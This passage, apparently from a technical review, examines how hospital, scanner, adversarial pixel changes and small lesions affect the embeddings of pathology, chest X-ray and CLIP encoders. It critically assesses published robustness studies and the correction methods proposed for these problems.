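| Phikon-v2 | −0.21 | 93.2% | −0.50 | 16.9% |
| Hibou-L | −0.44 | 99.3% | −0.66 | 12.1% |
| DINOv2-B (general images) | 0.05 | 34.5% | −0.18 | 68.0% |

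Even the best medians are modest. At a CRoMa of 0.20, the cosine distance to different tissue from the same hospital is 1.5 times the distance to the same tissue from another hospital. For normalised embeddings, cosine distance is half the squared ordinary distance, so the different tissue is only about 22% further away in ordinary distance. At a CRoMa of −0.44, the different tissue is about 38% closer.

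For every encoder, the lowest-scoring tenth of tiles had a negative average CRoMa, which Grisi and colleagues interpret as the hospital affecting the embeddings more than biology does. Some of these tiles may instead be hard to classify. If a tumour tile looks like normal tissue, the closest tiles may be normal ones from its own hospital, even when the hospital has little effect on the embeddings. Hard tiles are unlikely to explain most of the negative values, though. For GenBio-PathFM, a nearest-neighbour classifier mislabelled only 1.7% of tiles, after adjusting for class size, but 9.2% had a CRoMa of zero or below.

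DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary images, had a higher median than eleven tissue encoders, but it was the worst at separating tumour from normal tissue, with an accuracy of 0.919. Training on tissue therefore helped every tissue encoder recognise tumours, but often strengthened the hospital's influence.

More training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data, but there are large exceptions. Hibou-L, which had the lowest median, was trained on more than a million slides. H0-mini reached a median of 0.17 after training on about 6,000 slides, although it learned from the outputs of a larger encoder trained on 500,000. Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve tissue encoders under eleven realistic image changes and found diminishing returns from larger models.

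The encoders ranked similarly on the two other tile collections that Grisi and colleagues tested, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but the values were higher. On oesophageal tissue, all 20 medians were positive. Midnight-12k ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on both of the others. One of those comes from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection that was also Midnight-12k's only source of training images, which may have helped it there.

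### From embeddings to wrong labels

To test whether CRoMa predicts errors, Grisi and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes to recognise tissue types while raising the correlation between hospital and tissue type in the training data from 0 to 1. They kept the number of training tiles and the share of each hospital and tissue type constant. The test data were balanced, so guessing the tissue type from the hospital did not help there.

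They measured the loss as a share of the probe's accuracy above chance. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 removes all of the above-chance accuracy, while a fall from 0.95 to 0.79, which is nearly the same in relative terms, removes only about a third of it.

Encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less. When the test tiles came from the same hospitals as the training tiles, the rank correlation across the 20 encoders was 0.88 on Camelyon and 0.93 on the other two collections. For tiles from new hospitals it was lower, at 0.64 to 0.85, probably because unfamiliar stains and scanners cause additional errors.

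The older index predicted the losses almost as well, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 for familiar hospitals. An even simpler test measures how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies the hospital. The higher an encoder's accuracy on this test, the lower its median CRoMa tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.94. CRoMa therefore adds little to simpler measures for choosing an encoder. Its main advantage is that it scores every tile, which could show whether failures concentrate in one kind of tumour or patient, but Grisi and colleagues have not yet tested it for that purpose. CRoMa also requires someone to know and label the confounder in advance, and a label such as "hospital" combines the effects of staining, scanning and tissue preparation.

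### The same slide on several scanners

Scanning one slide on several machines isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue, stain and patient stay the same. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) had earlier suggested that scanners matter, using models that find dividing cells. Their F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of dividing cells found, was 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner. These models were trained directly on labelled images, without a frozen encoder.

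The scanner still affects the embeddings that newer encoders produce. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found scanner bias in tissue encoders using specimens scanned on several devices. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested seven encoders on PLISM, a public collection with 13 versions of the stain and seven scanners. The test took the embedding of one spot in the tissue and searched for the same spot among 256 candidates from another scanner. The top result was correct 75% to 98% of the time, depending on the encoder, and 56% to 83% of the time when the stain differed instead of the scanner. Part of that gap arises because the differently stained images show neighbouring sections, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

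To study how such changes affect predictions, Thiringer and colleagues took slides from 384 breast cancer patients at one Stockholm hospital and scanned each slide on five devices, two of them the same model. They tested 14 frozen encoders, 13 of them made for tissue. For each encoder, they trained classifiers on slides from TCGA to predict tumour grade and the status of three proteins that guide treatment. They then applied the classifiers to all five sets of scans.

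ROC-AUC stayed largely the same across scanners, but calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) changed. The predicted probabilities shifted systematically with the scanner, so a threshold that suits one scanner may be wrong for another.

A shared shift in the embeddings would produce this combination, since such a shift changes the scores but not their order. If a new scanner lowers every score by 1, for example, a slide with a probability of 0.60 falls to 0.36 and gets a negative label at the usual threshold of 0.5. Calculating ROC-AUC separately for each scanner can't reveal the problem. Calculating it on the pooled scans could, because a positive slide from one scanner might score below a negative slide from another.

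Thiringer and colleagues found that, for most of the encoders, changing the scanner moved slides' embeddings relative to each other rather than just shifting them all equally. None of the 14 encoders was reliably robust, and size, recency and amount of training data did not consistently predict which were more robust. Encoders trained on both images and text seemed more robust, but they were not among the best at predicting grade and protein status.

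### Correcting colours, embeddings or training data

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of every image towards a common reference. It doesn't directly address differences in sharpness or compression, and it may remove colour information that matters for the diagnosis. Batch correction works on the embeddings instead. The simplest form subtracts each hospital's average embedding from the embeddings of its tiles, which removes any shift they all share.

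Batch correction can remove signs of disease when diagnosis is correlated with hospital. If all tumours come from hospital A and all normal tissue from hospital B, the difference between the hospitals' average embeddings reflects the disease as well as the stain, and subtracting each hospital's average removes both. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections applied after training considerably reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that this was true even when they combined stain normalisation with batch correction.

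Training the classifier partly on labelled slides from the hospital that will use it can also help. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) reports that even a small share of such slides rapidly improved performance, though the test covered only one task and two sites. Labelling these slides also takes experts' time.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

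Two projects from 2026 change the encoder itself, so every classifier built on it can benefit. In one, Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their mean PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2 improved from 0.019 to 0.702. Its tile embeddings had grouped by hospital, but after fine-tuning they grouped by tissue and hardly at all by hospital. None of Camelyon's five centres had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

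*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* had no method section as of September 2026 and did not specify the training data or the objective, so other researchers can't repeat the procedure. Two of the improved encoders have been released.

That study offers a documented alternative called SPECTRA. It trains small added matrices (LoRA) on PLISM tiles that show the same spot under different scanners and stains. Each training step compares 900 spots under two conditions. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between spot $i$ under the first condition and spot $j$ under the second. Apart from some extra weights for similar tissue, the training minimises

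$$-\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{900}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.07,$$

averaged over the spots and both orderings of the conditions. The loss is low when each spot is closer to its own counterpart than to the other 899 spots. Since all 900 candidates share one scanner and stain, the encoder can't find the right one by recognising the scanner. It has to rely on the tissue.

Five encoders appear in both projects, and the gains are almost the same. The table gives the PathoROB index averaged over three datasets.

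| Encoder | Before | After fine-tuning by Filiot and colleagues | After SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

SPECTRA raised the PathoROB scores of all seven encoders it adapted, by 0.048 to 0.366. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the study also used PathoROB to choose which training checkpoint to keep. A fairer test used scanners and stains left out of training. In that test, searches for the same spot were correct at least 99% of the time across scanners and 88% to 93% of the time across stains.

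Other tasks improved much less. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% increase in overall performance, but this appears to be the average reduction in each encoder's summed rank across three benchmarks, not a gain in accuracy. Ranks can change a lot when scores are close. On one benchmark, the average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. On another, a benchmark of slide-level tasks, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. SPECTRA raised the average ROC-AUC on 38 slide-level tasks by 0.009 to 0.038.

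Fine-tuning sometimes made calibration worse, which matters because calibration was also what changed between scanners in the Stockholm slides. In Filiot and colleagues' results, calibration error rose for five of the ten encoders, although they say they observed no trade-off. With SPECTRA, it rose for four of seven. Both projects measured calibration on ordinary test sets, so it is still unknown whether fine-tuning makes probabilities more consistent between scanners.

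SPECTRA also lowered scores on one collection of TCGA tiles in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The original encoders may have scored higher there by relying on signs of which hospital a tile came from, in which case the lower scores better reflect how well they recognize tissue. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have removed useful information about the tissue. The experiments can't show which explanation is correct.

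Two other methods also add small trained components. Carloni and colleagues' ScanGen puts a network between the frozen encoder and the classifier and trains it on matched scans, but only for one diagnostic task at a time. *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features* (Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues, 2026) describes an adapter trained on strongly altered images, without matched scans. The resulting embeddings showed fewer signs of dataset-specific information.

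### Calibration from one slide

*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (Hou and Huang, 2026) introduces SLIDERULER, a method that corrects an encoder's embeddings while leaving the encoder frozen. It estimates the scanner's effect on one region of a slide from the other regions. It matches each of those regions to similar tissue from a reference scanner and takes the median difference. A linear map, trained beforehand on slides scanned on several devices, converts that difference into a correction for the region of interest. The hospital needs to scan each new slide only once.

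Hou and Huang tested two encoders on 48 slides, each scanned on five devices. The correction reduced the average distance between a region's embedding and its counterpart from the reference scanner by 16.3% to 38.5%. The reductions were smaller for scanners not used in training.

Only 6.3% to 8.9% of this gain came from the slide itself. When Hou and Huang replaced the other regions with regions from a different slide on the same scanner, the rest of the gain remained. For one encoder, Prost40M, a simpler linear correction that ignored the other regions reduced the distance by 48%, compared with 38.5% for SLIDERULER. But on unseen scanners, the simpler correction made the match noticeably worse in 20% of cases, compared with 3% for SLIDERULER.

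A shorter distance between embeddings does not guarantee a more consistent diagnosis. In simulated data, SLIDERULER reduced the share of tumour grades that changed with the scanner from 56.7% to 15.7%. Hou and Huang planned a similar test on real prostate biopsies but could not run it, because at most six patients had suitable scans and the test required ten.

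## Chest X-rays with invisible pixel changes or very small lesions

A change too faint for a radiologist to notice can alter a chest X-ray classifier's diagnosis, while a small lesion that should alter the diagnosis can leave the embedding almost unchanged. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89% to about 62% with faint pixel changes. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) found almost no usable trace of very small altered spots in whole-image embeddings. Few outsiders have the access needed for the attack, and some of the scores that Muthyala and colleagues report for local embeddings are too good to be credible. Still, the same encoder can have both faults, because averaging over an image preserves a faint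 change spread across it but dilutes a strong change confined to one spot.

### An attack on a three-class classifier

Gabriel and Yusuf used DenseNet121, an image classifier first trained on ordinary photographs. They replaced its last layer and trained it on 600 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs. They tested it on 150 more, 50 from each class.

Their attack, the Fast Gradient Method, calculates how the classifier's error would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. It then changes every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the error:

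$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct label and $J$ the error. This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient $\nabla_x J$. It takes only one step, so an attack that recalculates the gradient along the way, as DeepFool does, could probably do more damage with the same $\epsilon$.

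The smallest change they tried was $\epsilon=0.021$.

| Correct label | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | 95% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78% | 42% | 29–56% |
| COVID-19 | 100% | 72% | 58–83% |
| Other pneumonia | 90% | 70% | 56–81% |

Gabriel and Yusuf give no intervals for the separate classes, so the ones above were calculated with Wilson's method from the 50 images in each class. For all 150 images they report 62.0%, with an interval of 54.2% to 69.8%, and elsewhere 61.3%, which is one image fewer. The overall fall is far too large to be chance. But 50 images per class are too few to establish that normal X-rays are more vulnerable than the others, a result Gabriel and Yusuf stress.

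The classifier made most of its errors by labelling images as other pneumonia. It gave this label to 24 of the 50 normal images and 13 of the 50 COVID-19 images.

The intervals also leave out the uncertainty from testing only one classifier, which was trained on very little data. It reached 100% accuracy on its training images by the fifth pass, and Gabriel and Yusuf acknowledge that it may have overfitted in a way that a clinical product would not.

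They also tried to undo the attack. Taking a majority vote over five flipped or shifted copies of each image raised accuracy to 72.7%. Blurring the attacked images lowered it to 34.7%, about the level of guessing. They conclude that blurring destroys the detail needed for diagnosis, which is plausible. However, they do not report accuracy for blurred images without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the blurring alone.

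Gabriel and Yusuf examined the predicted labels but not the embeddings. DenseNet121's last layer is a linear classifier that takes an embedding of 1,024 numbers, and the attack doesn't change the classifier's weights. Every changed label therefore means that the embedding crossed a decision boundary, but the experiment doesn't show how far it moved.

### How large the pixel changes were

Gabriel and Yusuf describe $\epsilon=0.021$ as 2.1% of the full intensity range, or about 5 of 255 grey levels. But they also say they normalised the images, which divides each pixel value by about 0.225. If they added the attack after normalising, the real change was only $0.021\times0.225\approx0.5\%$ of the range, or 1.2 grey levels. The order of these steps is unclear from their description.

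The researchers claim that nobody can see the change, based on their own inspection of some examples. No radiologist tried to tell the attacked images from the originals. The change is almost certainly invisible at 1.2 grey levels, but at 5 levels a pattern might be visible in a smooth, dark part of the image.

Aimed changes add up across all the numbers in the input, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 of them. Suppose that each of them affects the difference between two classes' scores with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every number by 0.021 in the worst direction moves that difference by

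$$0.021\times150{,}528\times0.001\approx3.2,$$

which is enough to lower a probability of 0.90 to 0.28. With randomly chosen directions, the typical movement is only 0.008.

This bears on Gabriel and Yusuf's broader suggestion that clinical systems may already be failing because of scanner calibration, JPEG compression and faulty transmission, which change pixels by similar amounts. Those changes are not designed to fool the classifier, however. They may do some harm, as the tissue scanners did, but only a test with real compression or scanners could show how much.

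### How far attacks move an embedding

Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, measured the movement of the embeddings as well as the diagnoses. They tested four frozen encoders of a type called JEPA, which learns by predicting the embedding of a hidden part of an image from the visible parts. CheXWorld, RadJEPA and X-WIN learned from medical images, and I-JEPA learned from ordinary photographs. (The original X-WIN was not available, so Mansur and colleagues trained their own version on a smaller collection of CT scans.)

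A small trained network adjusts each embedding before a linear classifier predicts 14 findings. The formula in Mansur and colleagues' paper uses the adjusted embeddings, so the cosines they report depend on both this network and the encoder.

They used two attacks that don't need the model's weights. SPSA makes small random changes to the image, measures how far each one moves the embedding and uses these measurements to estimate the most damaging direction. The Boundary Attack starts with a random change large enough to alter the prediction, then shrinks it while keeping the prediction altered. They also added noise and changed the brightness and contrast. The table shows ROC-AUC on 1,000 test images, averaged over the 14 findings.

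| Change to the image | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SPSA, ε = 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Brightness × 2.2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Contrast × 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

I-JEPA's embeddings moved far from the originals, with cosine similarity falling to 0.39 under the Boundary Attack and 0.33 under noise (angles of 67 and 71 degrees). But the pixel changes were probably visible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.50 almost hides the image. The Boundary Attack had only 80 queries to shrink a large random change, and Mansur and colleagues don't report its final size.

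How far the embeddings moved was again a poor predictor of how much ROC-AUC fell. Under changes of brightness and contrast, the cosine similarity fell as low as 0.39 for CheXWorld and 0.41 for X-WIN, but ROC-AUC was worse at other settings where the embeddings had moved less. The lowest cosines occurred at the setting that reduces brightness to 30% of the original or contrast to 20%. Mansur and colleagues treat this as the mildest setting and find the result odd, but these are large reductions. Darkening every image probably moves all the embeddings in a similar direction, which barely affects ROC-AUC.

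Neither attack had much effect on the three encoders trained on medical images. This is weak evidence of robustness, because their ROC-AUC was only 0.58 to 0.63 before the attacks, and 0.5 is chance level. The trained network between encoder and classifier may partly explain the low scores. A linear classifier trained directly on I-JEPA's embeddings reached 0.75, compared with 0.65 when that network was used.

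An attacker can also target the embedding directly. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a faint noise pattern optimised to minimise the cosine similarity between the embeddings of clean and altered tissue images. The optimisation requires only a frozen encoder and a collection of images, without diagnoses. The journal version, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, evaluates the pattern on a set of 100,000 colorectal tissue tiles, using a linear classifier trained on the embeddings.

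### Whether a deliberate attack is plausible

An attacker would have to alter the X-ray after the scanner produces it and before the classifier receives it. Someone with that access to a hospital's systems could instead swap two patients' images or edit the report, without knowing anything about machine learning. The advantage of a faint pattern is that a radiologist who checks the image sees nothing wrong. The pattern would do the most harm where nobody checks the image, or where software decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first. The motive might be sabotage, or money if a diagnosis justifies a payment.

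The attacker also needs information about the classifier. Gabriel and Yusuf accept that their white-box attack may overstate the real risk. Mansur and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that an attacker can send images to a system and see the results. But their version of SPSA uses the embedding, which a diagnostic product would not normally output. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted labels, and it lowered the ROC-AUC of the three medical encoders by no more than 0.01.

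Attacks are more dangerous when they transfer between models. The noise pattern for tissue images was optimised on one encoder, UNI2-h, but it also degraded six others whose weights the attack never used. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) warns that attacks may transfer between chest X-ray models too. An attacker could therefore prepare a pattern on a public encoder without access to the hospital's own. If the same pattern works on every image, the attacker also does not need to compute a new one for each patient.

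The pattern must also survive the processing between the scanner and the classifier. Gabriel and Yusuf attacked images already reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. Hospital files are much larger, and shrinking them averages neighbouring pixels, which would remove much of a fine pattern unless the attacker had allowed for it.

Neither Gabriel and Yusuf nor Mansur and colleagues report an attack on a working hospital system. An insider could carry out a targeted attack, but accidents are more likely to alter images. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* points out that accidental cropping can also change a model's behaviour, and that the distinction between natural and malicious changes is becoming less clear.

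### Small spots that the whole-image embedding misses

Muthyala and colleagues studied the opposite problem, where an embedding fails to capture a small change in the image. They altered one small spot in half of a collection of X-rays and trained a linear probe on the embeddings to tell the altered images from the rest. If the probe does no better than chance, the embeddings contain no trace of the change that a linear classifier can use.

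The study covers six frozen encoders. Five are vision transformers, which compute a vector for each patch of the image and usually also a summary vector for the whole image. Most developers use the summary vector as the embedding. The sixth, a ResNet-50, has a different architecture and served as a control in some tests. The three collections contain 492,724 X-rays in total, but the probes used only 61,070 of the 243,324 images in the largest collection.

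For each altered image, Muthyala and colleagues compared the whole-image embedding, the average of all patch vectors, and the average of the vectors for only those patches that touch the altered spot. The table shows the range of ROC-AUC across the five transformers on one collection, NIH-CXR14, whose images are 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Altered spot | Share of image | Whole-image embedding | All patches | Affected patches |
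|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels, blurred | 0.0015% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.994–1.000 |
| 32 × 32 pixels, faint fine grid | 0.098% | 0.500–0.527 | 0.500–0.533 | 0.999–1.000 |
| 64 × 64 pixels, motion blur | 0.39% | 0.527–0.726 | 0.528–0.726 | 1.000 |

Muthyala and colleagues' abstract gives a range of 0.500 to 0.524 for whole-image embeddings. This covers most results for the smallest spots, but not the whole study. MedSigLIP, one of the two highest-scoring encoders, reached 0.604 on squares of 8 by 8 random pixels and 0.77 on some of the 64-pixel blurs.

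Many of the spots were clearly present in the pixels. A ResNet-50 trained directly on the altered images achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.978 even for circles with a radius of one pixel.

### How averaging dilutes a local signal

If one of $N$ patch vectors changes by $\Delta$, their average moves by only $\Delta/N$, as with a single word in a long clinical note. Whether a probe can still detect this shift depends on how much the average varies between images for other reasons.

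Take a single coordinate, and let $s$ be its standard deviation across images for any one patch. Patches from the same image tend to vary together, because exposure and body size affect all of them. If $\rho$ is the correlation between patches, and a lesion shifts $k$ of them by $\Delta$, the shift in the average, measured in its own standard deviations, is

$$\frac{k\Delta/N}{s\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/N}}.$$

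Suppose a lesion shifts one patch by ten standard deviations, which a local probe would detect without error. With $N=1{,}024$ and $\rho=0.1$, the average shifts by only 0.03 standard deviations, and the expected ROC-AUC is 0.51. If the lesion covers nine patches, the average shifts by 0.28 standard deviations and the ROC-AUC rises to 0.58. Larger spots are also easier to detect with real encoders.

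A transformer's encoder learns how much weight to give each patch in the summary vector, so unlike a plain average, the vector could in principle emphasise a patch that contains a lesion. It seldom did so for these spots, since the whole-image embeddings scored about the same as the plain average.

Training may discourage an encoder from reflecting small blurs in its embeddings. DINOv2's training method, for example, rewards an encoder for giving similar embeddings to differently cropped and blurred versions of the same image, so the encoder learns to ignore small blurs. Training on X-rays didn't help. RAD-DINO, which has the same architecture as DINOv2 but learned from X-rays, scored about 0.54 on the 64-pixel blurs, compared with about 0.61 for DINOv2.

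### Doubts about the near-perfect local scores

The scores near 1.0 assume that the probe is given the location of the change, and even then some are hard to believe. For the 4-by-4-pixel blur, Muthyala and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a small window centred on the spot, and it reached only 0.685. BiomedCLIP reportedly scored 0.998, even though it first shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves the spot less than one pixel wide.

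The same doubt applies to the fine grid, whose lines repeat every 3 pixels in the original image. The encoders work on images at most 518 pixels wide. At that width the lines would repeat every 1.5 pixels, but an image can't represent a pattern that repeats more often than every 2 pixels, so most of the grid should have vanished before the encoder received the image.

One possible explanation is how Muthyala and colleagues define the local embedding. For altered images, it is the average over the patches that touch the spot, but they don't say which patches they averaged for unaltered images. If they used all the patches there, or a different number, the probe could have learned to recognise how the patches were averaged instead of the alteration. It would then score close to 1.0 whatever the spot contained.

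Muthyala and colleagues argue from the local scores that shrinking the images did not destroy the signal. This reasoning fails if the scores have another cause. Their control experiment gives more believable results. They altered images that were already the size each encoder expects, so no shrinking took place. A 4-pixel spot was then undetectable from either the local or the whole-image embedding. For spots of 16 and 32 pixels, the local embedding scored 0.692 to 0.994 and the whole-image embedding 0.505 to 0.895. Averaging over the image still lost information, but less than the main results suggest.

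The clinical meaning of the smallest spots is also doubtful. On a typical chest X-ray, 4 pixels span about 1.5 millimetres. Sixteen slightly blurred pixels are not a sign of disease, so an encoder that does not respond to them is working correctly. A nodule is usually brighter than the tissue around it, and an encoder could respond to that brightness without responding to a blur. Muthyala and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe detecting these blurred spots as a necessary condition for diagnosing small lesions.

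*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds synthetic disease to real chest X-rays while keeping the patient's anatomy, and 93% of the results appeared realistic in reader studies. Testing whether an embedding responds to such an edit would be more informative about diagnosis than testing it with blurred pixels.

### Small and large lesions in real X-rays

Muthyala and colleagues also tested real lesions, using 3,543 X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around 1,462 calcifications, nodules and masses. The median calcification covered 0.07% of the image, the median nodule 0.19% and the median mass 2.1%. The researchers trained probes on whole-image embeddings to detect each type and compared the results for lesions above and below the median size.

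Large lesions were easier to detect than small ones in 14 of the 15 combinations of encoder and lesion type, and the average gap in ROC-AUC over all 15 was 0.11. The largest gap was 0.243, for RAD-DINO on nodules, where ROC-AUC was 0.854 for images with large nodules and 0.611 for images with small ones.

The gap was smaller in a second analysis, which counted each box separately instead of each image. RAD-DINO's gap for nodules shrank from 0.243 to 0.045, the average gap fell to 0.05, and the small lesions scored higher in five of the 15 combinations. Images with nodules contain two or three on average, so this analysis counts an image full of small nodules many times, and such an image may be easy to recognise as a whole. The groups were also small. The test set contained only 31 masses, and Muthyala and colleagues estimate that a gap would need to be about 0.33 to be detectable there.

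Probes that used only the patches inside each box scored 0.899 to 0.991, compared with 0.562 to 0.862 for whole-image embeddings, and did about equally well on small and large lesions. This suggests that averaging is responsible for the gap between small and large lesions. The gap alone doesn't prove it, because small lesions are harder to see by any method.

This comparison probably overstates the benefit. Its negative examples were random regions of the same size as the lesions, from images without that type of lesion. Nodules lie in the lungs, but a random region might fall on a shoulder or the dark background. A local probe can reject such a region even if the local embedding contains no information about nodules. The whole-image embedding doesn't depend on the region, so it doesn't get this advantage. Muthyala and colleagues expect a different choice of negatives to leave the difference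 between the two methods unchanged, but easy negatives favour the local probe. Random regions within the lungs would be a fairer test.

In practice, the lesion's location isn't known in advance, and a system that checks every patch has many more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a local probe has a ROC-AUC of 0.95, the image has 1,024 patches that vary independently, and the hospital accepts false alarms on 5% of healthy images. The probe can then flag only about one healthy patch in 20,000, and at that threshold it finds just 6% of lesions that occupy a single patch. The real loss would be smaller because neighbouring patches are not independent. But a local ROC-AUC of 0.95 clearly doesn't mean the probe would perform as well when searching a whole image, and Muthyala and colleagues describe their local results as an upper limit.

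Another approach is to let the classifier learn which patches matter. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on whole-image features and introduces CheXFound, which combines them with patch embeddings and does not need the disease's location as input. Muthyala and colleagues reported that it classified diseases better than pipelines using only whole-image embeddings from RAD-DINO or BiomedCLIP. Part of the improvement may come from CheXFound's larger encoder and training set.

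### Stability and sensitivity

An encoder that gave every X-ray the same embedding would pass any test of stability, but it would be useless for diagnosis.

Real encoders can score well in a similar way. Muthyala and colleagues trained probes to detect an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions, then altered one small spot in each test image. No encoder lost more than 0.0013 in ROC-AUC on average, and none of the 81 tests showed a significant loss for RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP. However, the embeddings of these two encoders also responded least to the 64-pixel blurs, and RAD-DINO has the largest gap between small and large nodules, so the lack of significant loss doesn't by itself show that they are robust.

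Mansur and colleagues tested four encoders. I-JEPA's embeddings were the easiest to move with noise and attacks, but they were also the most useful for diagnosis. A linear classifier reached a ROC-AUC of 0.75 with them and no more than 0.67 with those of any other encoder. Four encoders are too few to establish a general rule, but these results show that ranking encoders by stability can put the most useful one last.

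Training for stability carries the same risk. Mansur and colleagues retrained the small network after each encoder on clean and altered images together, with a penalty of

$$1-\cos(z,z')$$

for any difference between the embedding $z$ of a clean image and the embedding $z'$ of its altered copy. The cosine rose above 0.97 in nearly every case. The penalty would also be zero if all patients had the same embedding, and only the part of the training that rewards correct diagnoses works against this. Mansur and colleagues do not report whether the embeddings of different patients became more alike. The diagnoses did improve for most encoders. I-JEPA even scored higher on altered images after retraining (0.68 on average) than on clean images before it (0.65), so some of the gain must come from better training in general and not from stability.

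Low sensitivity to small lesions doesn't protect an encoder against attacks either. An attack like Gabriel and Yusuf's changes every part of the image. If it shifts all $N$ patch vectors by $\delta$ in the same direction, their average also shifts by $\delta$. With 1,024 patches, a lesion that changes only one patch vector moves the average by 1/1,024 of that change, so an attack can move the average equally far by shifting every patch vector only about a thousandth as much. DenseNet121 also averages over the image, but over only 49 positions.

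How well a probe detects a change that matters depends on how far that change moves the embedding relative to changes that don't matter. Suppose that, along the direction a probe uses, ordinary differences in exposure and positioning spread one encoder's embeddings by 0.02, and a nodule shifts them by 0.01. In a second encoder, the spread is 0.20 and the shift is 0.40. The first encoder is ten times as stable under these ordinary differences, but a probe would detect nodules with a ROC-AUC of only about 0.64, compared with about 0.92 for the second.

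## Searching images and clinical documents with embeddings

A search engine has a decision boundary for every pair of documents, whereas a probe with two labels has only one. Moving the query slightly therefore almost always swaps some results, though often only far down the list. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, found that rewording a query changed many of the images it retrieved. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, found that encoders not trained for search place clinical documents very close together and often fail to find the right one. A correction called whitening improved these encoders' results but made encoders trained for search slightly worse. The test used only 100 documents at a time, and its design may have exaggerated the improvement.

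### When two results swap places

For a query $q$, the order of two documents $u$ and $v$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $q\cdot(u-v)$, so an edit that lowers both scores by 0.05 leaves the order unchanged.

Suppose the scores are 0.912 and 0.909 and the documents have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with each other. The gap is 0.003, and the documents are $\sqrt{2-2\times0.9}\approx0.447$ apart. Turning the query by 1 degree moves it by 0.0175, so the gap can change by at most

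$$0.0175\times0.447\approx0.008.$$

That is more than enough to swap the two documents, since a turn of 0.4 degrees in the worst direction would do it. But a random turn of 1 degree in 768 dimensions typically changes the gap by only $0.008/\sqrt{768}\approx0.0003$, a tenth of the change needed to swap them. Even a random turn of about 10 degrees would swap them only one time in six.

The gaps between scores also shrink further down the list, because many more documents have middling scores than very high ones. If the scores of a million documents follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average gap is about 0.01 between the 1st and 2nd results, 0.001 between the 10th and 11th, and 0.0001 between the 100th and 101st. A random 1-degree turn would then usually leave the top results in place but reorder those around the 100th.

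### Rewording a search for images

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. A user can then search unlabelled images by typing a description. Tran and Rossetto tested seven versions of CLIP with 190 queries from TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of video search. They searched about a million still frames, one from each shot in a large set of web videos.

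Five of the versions were ordinary CLIP models of different sizes, including a multilingual one. FARE2-H14 was further trained to resist single-character changes, and EVA02-L14 used a large language model as its text encoder. Tran and Rossetto edited each query in several ways and compared the new ranking with the original. The table summarises in words their charts of the results for each kind of edit.

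| Edit | Examples | Overlap with the original ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Punctuation, capital letters, typing errors | Fairly high, but not complete |
| Structure | Keeping only the nouns or keywords, with or without shuffling them | Considerably lower |
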